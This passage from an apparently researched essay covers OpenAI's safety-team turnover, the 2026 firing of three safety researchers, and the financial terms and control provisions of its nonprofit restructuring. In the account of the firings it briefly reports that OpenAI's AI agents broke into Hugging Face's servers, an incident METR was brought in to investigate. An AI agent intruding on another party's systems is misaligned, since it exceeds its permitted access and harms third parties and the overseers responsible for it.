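### Safety staff in 2025 and 2026

The work on catastrophic risks kept changing leaders. In April 2025 Lovely reported in Obsolete that Candela, who had taken over the Preparedness team from Madry nine months earlier, had quietly stepped down to become an "intern" on a team applying AI to health care. OpenAI said it had put all safety governance under a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders would serve one-year terms, and had spread the preparedness work across several teams. Rotating leaders can bring in fresh judgement, as OpenAI argued, but they may also find it harder to gain the standing to resist a launch.

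One former senior employee told Lovely that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Another said that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was responsible. Both were anonymous, but they complained about problems with authority and follow-through that resignations show only indirectly.

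OpenAI's conduct that month was mixed. It released the GPT-4.1 model without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. It also published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, was "overall happy" with the update, but criticised the company for quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

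In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work by subject among senior staff on existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team could now assess all the risks together. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). That same month, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company classed as critical. A company that had stopped caring about safety probably wouldn't have done that, so reorganising a safety team doesn't always mean abandoning its work.

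The October 2026 dismissals are a different kind of evidence because OpenAI removed the safety staff itself. The Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

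The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit, to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

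Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make a system safer. OpenAI gave no further details of what the three had done, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforced an ordinary rule or punished people for being too open with an evaluator. OpenAI's remaining staff may not be able to tell either. In 2024 Brundage had told his colleagues that they almost always overestimated the downsides of raising concerns. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissal was already making people less willing to disagree openly.

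## Would the conversion cost the nonprofit money and control?

Critics of the conversion objected that the nonprofit would get too little for its share of OpenAI's future profits, and that no payment could make up for losing control of a company that might build AGI. Under the final deal, in October 2025, the nonprofit kept much of its control but gave up its claim to the largest profits.

### How much were the profits worth?

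In October 2024 the press reported that the nonprofit would get at least a quarter of the new company. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* valued that stake at about $37.5 billion. In response, Mowshowitz concluded in *The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?* that such a deal would be one of the largest thefts in history, mostly for Microsoft's benefit.

He restated the argument a year later in *OpenAI moves to complete potentially the largest theft*. Most of the money OpenAI might make is in the few futures where its profits pass $1 trillion. The old profit cap would have sent most of the money in those futures to the nonprofit, but ordinary shares give the nonprofit the same fraction however much OpenAI makes.

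How much the nonprofit stood to lose depends on terms that OpenAI never published. Matt Levine tried to work them out in his Bloomberg column Money Stuff (*Who Owns OpenAI?*, 2024), using a Wall Street Journal report on how Microsoft would share in the profits after investing $13.75 billion. Earlier investors take the first $194 million, and Microsoft takes 75% of the next $17.3 billion. Microsoft then takes 49%, employees 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%, until Microsoft reaches its cap. The nonprofit gets everything after that.

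Levine didn't know the profit cap, so for illustration he assumed that Microsoft's was ten times its investment, or $137.5 billion. Microsoft would reach that cap when OpenAI's total profits came to about $272 billion. Mowshowitz later cited $272 billion as Levine's estimate of the old profit cap, but the figure rests on a multiple that Levine had made up.

Still, the example shows how the nonprofit's old claim on profits worked. The nonprofit would have received about $5 billion of the first $272 billion in profits and everything after that. The table compares this with a flat 26%, the stake it eventually received.

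| OpenAI's total profits | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | A 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | $3 billion | $41 billion |
| $360 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $733 billion | $260 billion |

Once total profits *P* (in billions of dollars) exceed $272 billion, the nonprofit's old share of them is (*P* − 266.5) / *P*, which reaches 26% at about $360 billion. If the nonprofit received nothing below the cap, the break-even point would be about $368 billion. The calculation leaves out the delay before profits arrive and the investors who joined in October 2024 or later, and it assumes that everyone else's claim ends when Microsoft's does.

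Two forecasts with the same average profit can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the deal. If OpenAI is certain to make $290 billion, the nonprofit would get about $23 billion under the old terms and $75 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI instead has a 90% chance of making $100 billion and a 10% chance of making $2 trillion, the average is still $290 billion and the 26% stake is still worth $75 billion, but the nonprofit's claim under the old terms is worth about $175 billion.

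The unknown cap matters just as much. Chan Loui, the UCLA nonprofit specialist, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment, though Levine thought that implausible. With that cap, the break-even point rises from $360 billion to about $3.7 trillion, so someone who expects OpenAI to become a very large but ordinary technology company should consider 26% a good price. Mowshowitz's charge of theft holds only if the cap is lower or OpenAI has a real chance of making many trillions in profit.

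Other evidence about the size of the claim was indirect. Transformer found that OpenAI's tax filing listed no "controlled entities", which Chan Loui took to mean that the nonprofit had a right to at most half of future profits. Half of the $157 billion valuation would be $78.5 billion, about twice the reported offer. Chan Loui also pointed out on the podcast that investors were fighting to remove the cap, which they would be unlikely to do if they never expected to reach it. That is decent evidence, but investors had another reason to want the cap removed. Levine noted that new shareholders would struggle to value their stock while Microsoft held such a strange claim on the profits.

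He also noted that OpenAI could have become a for-profit company without changing Microsoft's claim. Mowshowitz made a similar point in 2025, saying he could see why new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but not why investors who had already accepted a cap should have it removed.

The nonprofit was also in a weak position to negotiate. Its 2022 accounts showed about $19 million in assets. It had its own lawyers, but Chan Loui knew of no valuation expert working for it alone. She thought Goldman Sachs, the bank on OpenAI's side, was representing the whole organisation against Microsoft.

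### Could anyone pay for control?

Buyers normally pay extra for enough shares to control a company. In *Why did Elon Musk just offer to buy control of OpenAI*, posted on LessWrong in February 2025, Lovely put the usual premium at 20–30% of a company's value and the highest at 70%. OpenAI was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $300 billion, so the nonprofit's control might have been worth from $60 billion to $210 billion. Musk's group had just bid $97.4 billion for that control and promised to match any higher offer. The board turned the bid down, but Lovely thought it would have to explain why it should accept less from OpenAI's own investors.

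Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit was entitled to this premium. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that the law didn't require a separate payment for control. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost.

Chan Loui doubted that money could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. Most corporate foundations matter because of their grants, but she thought OpenAI's nonprofit mattered because it sat inside a company developing AGI, and only from there could it make sure that the work was safe. "It's not a numerical amount," she told 80,000 Hours. "It's a position that is rare." Rob Wiblin, the host, added that foundations working on AI already struggled to spend more than a few billion dollars well, so even an enormous endowment might give the nonprofit less influence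 than its place inside OpenAI. He also worried that it would be paid in shares it couldn't sell for years, and that the decisive period might be over by the time it had cash to spend on AI safety.

According to The Decoder, Brundage also feared that under the December 2024 plan, a well-funded nonprofit would become an excuse for the for-profit company to behave like a "normal company". He thought the mission should shape the company's decisions about products, prices and safety.

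But Chan Loui also gave the best argument for selling. The nonprofit's purpose required AGI research, the research required investors, and the investors might refuse to put in more money while the nonprofit was in charge. If they did, the board would control a company that was falling behind Google and Anthropic. She suspected the board had already lost practical control after November 2023, and suggested to Transformer that the best it could hope for might be to "take the money and run". Wiblin wasn't sure the investors' threats were real, since a financial firm with no quarrel with the nonprofit might still accept a return of up to 100 times its money.

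### OpenAI's case

OpenAI gave its own argument on 27 December 2024. It said its founders had been wrong in 2015 to think that progress would depend more on top researchers' ideas than on large computing clusters. Its 2019 cost estimate was also out of date, because major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. If the mission depended on being at the frontier, OpenAI had to raise money on terms that large investors would accept.

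OpenAI also argued that commercial success had served the mission. It had learned from selling products that safety in the real world was different from what it had expected in the lab. More than 300 million people used ChatGPT every week, most of them for free, so the public was already getting some of the benefits that the founders had expected only after AGI. OpenAI now saw its mission as a continuous task that no single system would complete.

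OpenAI said the old structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the business. The new plan would give the nonprofit its own leaders and one of the largest endowments in history, worth many times what donors had given.

The case for more capital is strong, and even Chan Loui and Wiblin agreed that OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had relied on donations. OpenAI's statement makes a weaker case for ending nonprofit control, because it explains why investors wanted ordinary shares but not why issuing them required ending that control. OpenAI also never explained how the planned charitable work would make AGI safer.

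### Why had Altman given the power away?

LessWrong's writers found it odd that Altman was trying to dismantle a structure he had largely designed. In the comments on one of Mowshowitz's round-ups that autumn, a reader quoted a popular explanation from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist.

Gwern argued that Altman had been sincere. He had drafted the for-profit plan, voted for the board members who could later fire him, and turned down equity he could easily have had. Gwern thought this would have been a terrible way to fake virtue, because nothing caused OpenAI more confusion and bad publicity than its double structure. In his account, Altman felt "giver's remorse" once OpenAI succeeded beyond anything he had expected, and persuaded himself that the mission now required him to be in charge. The old board, on this account, had good reason to be slow to distrust Altman, since he had given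 it its power.

Unlike simple greed, this account explains both the generosity and the reversal. But outsiders cannot observe a change of heart, and Gwern gave no date or document for it. The commenter who shared the quotation still found Altman's motives mysterious.

In November 2024, Habryka gathered emails released in Musk's lawsuit and on OpenAI's blog into *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He imagined the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit, with the people building it getting "startup-like compensation" if it worked.

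A month later he proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. The researchers would be rewarded with shares in other startups, so that they wouldn't profit directly from what they built. He also said that whoever ran the team probably shouldn't sit on the governing board, though he later did both. In November he planned to include a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

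Musk was less attached to the nonprofit form. He replied that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, because paying staff partly in shares of Altman's startup fund muddied their incentives. But in December he drafted the announcement that described OpenAI as free from any obligation to generate financial returns.

These emails fit the first half of Gwern's account, since Altman was proposing limits on profit and on his own authority before anyone had forced him to. They also show that he wanted large rewards for staff from the start, but they can't show what he thought once OpenAI was worth $157 billion.

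### The plan changes

Opposition grew in the spring of 2025. In April, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Ngo and Campbell, argued in a brief in Musk's lawsuit that ending nonprofit control would violate the company's mission. Later that month, the Not for Private Gain letter made the same case to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the plan.

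On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The business would still become a PBC, and Fortune (2025) reported that the profit cap would go. Altman described the result as "a more understandable structure". Mowshowitz was suspicious, pointing out in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* that OpenAI promised the nonprofit a large shareholding without saying how large. In September the board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion.

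Both attorneys general conditionally accepted the deal on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion. The foundation also got a warrant, which lets it acquire more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI didn't disclose how many shares the warrant covered.

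The foundation can choose the PBC's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release or demand safety measures. The directors must not consider profit when they decide safety questions. According to 80,000 Hours' *The nonprofit refuses to die*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, the state attorneys general can meet the foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their monitoring. The attorneys general also hired financial advisers to check that the price was fair.

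### Rescue or robbery?

The deal was a large improvement on the December 2024 plan, which had proposed an entirely separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. Mowshowitz thought this comparison made the deal look better than it was. He likened it to a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half. He estimated that the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion, even if its new powers were as strong as its old ones.

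Mowshowitz also thought Microsoft had done suspiciously well. It had reportedly held 32.5% before the deal. If that figure left out the nonprofit's claim, giving the nonprofit 26% should have reduced Microsoft's stake to 24%, but Microsoft got 27%. Mowshowitz admitted he had no inside information, and the calculation fails if the 32.5% meant something else.

Some LessWrong commenters disputed the charge of theft. One argued that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation already assumed a conversion, so critics couldn't use it to measure what the nonprofit would have owned without one. Another thought the nonprofit now had a smaller share of a bigger company, and that nobody could tell whether it had lost or gained without careful modelling.

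The second commenter also suggested that the board may have designed the warrant to partly replace the original profit cap, which was 100 times the investment. Microsoft's stake was worth about ten times what it had invested, and the warrant would start to pay after another tenfold rise, making 100 times in total. The arithmetic is right, and a tenfold rise would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion, not far above the $3.7 trillion at which the old terms would have become worth more to the nonprofit than a 26% stake if Microsoft's cap was 100 times. But the warrant covers an undisclosed number of shares, so it could be worth a great deal or very little, while the old terms gave the nonprofit a claim to everything above the cap.

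Mowshowitz was closer to the deal's defenders on control than his title suggests. He called the provisions about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. He said they would matter more than the money if they lasted, but he doubted they would. The foundation can replace the PBC's directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, and that extra step could be harmful in an emergency. The two boards were also nearly identical at the time, and Mowshowitz considered both to be under Altman's influence, so the foundation's board might not want to use its power to overrule the company.

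The foundation's first spending plans raised the same doubt. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", technical work to reduce AI's risks. Mowshowitz thought the health work was worthwhile but outside the foundation's mission. A commenter replied that curing disease is one of the main ways AGI is supposed to benefit humanity. Another answered that companies will fund profitable medicine anyway, while few others are offering $25 billion for safety.

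### The trial and after

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, because the jury found that he had sued too late. Musk had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it into a money-making business. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury reached its decision in less than two hours. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

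The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict left the restructuring in place without a ruling on whether it was fair. Even a win for Musk on the merits might not have restored the old structure, since Chan Loui predicted in 2024 that a court unhappy with the deal would order more compensation and leave the restructuring alone.

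The new controls depend mainly on the foundation's willingness to use them and the states' willingness to check. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) found that the foundation had made some, perhaps slow, progress on its charitable work. It also found early signs that the foundation wasn't overseeing the company as closely as the agreements intended, and might lack the staff and access to do so. Much of the evidence that could confirm or refute this isn't public.
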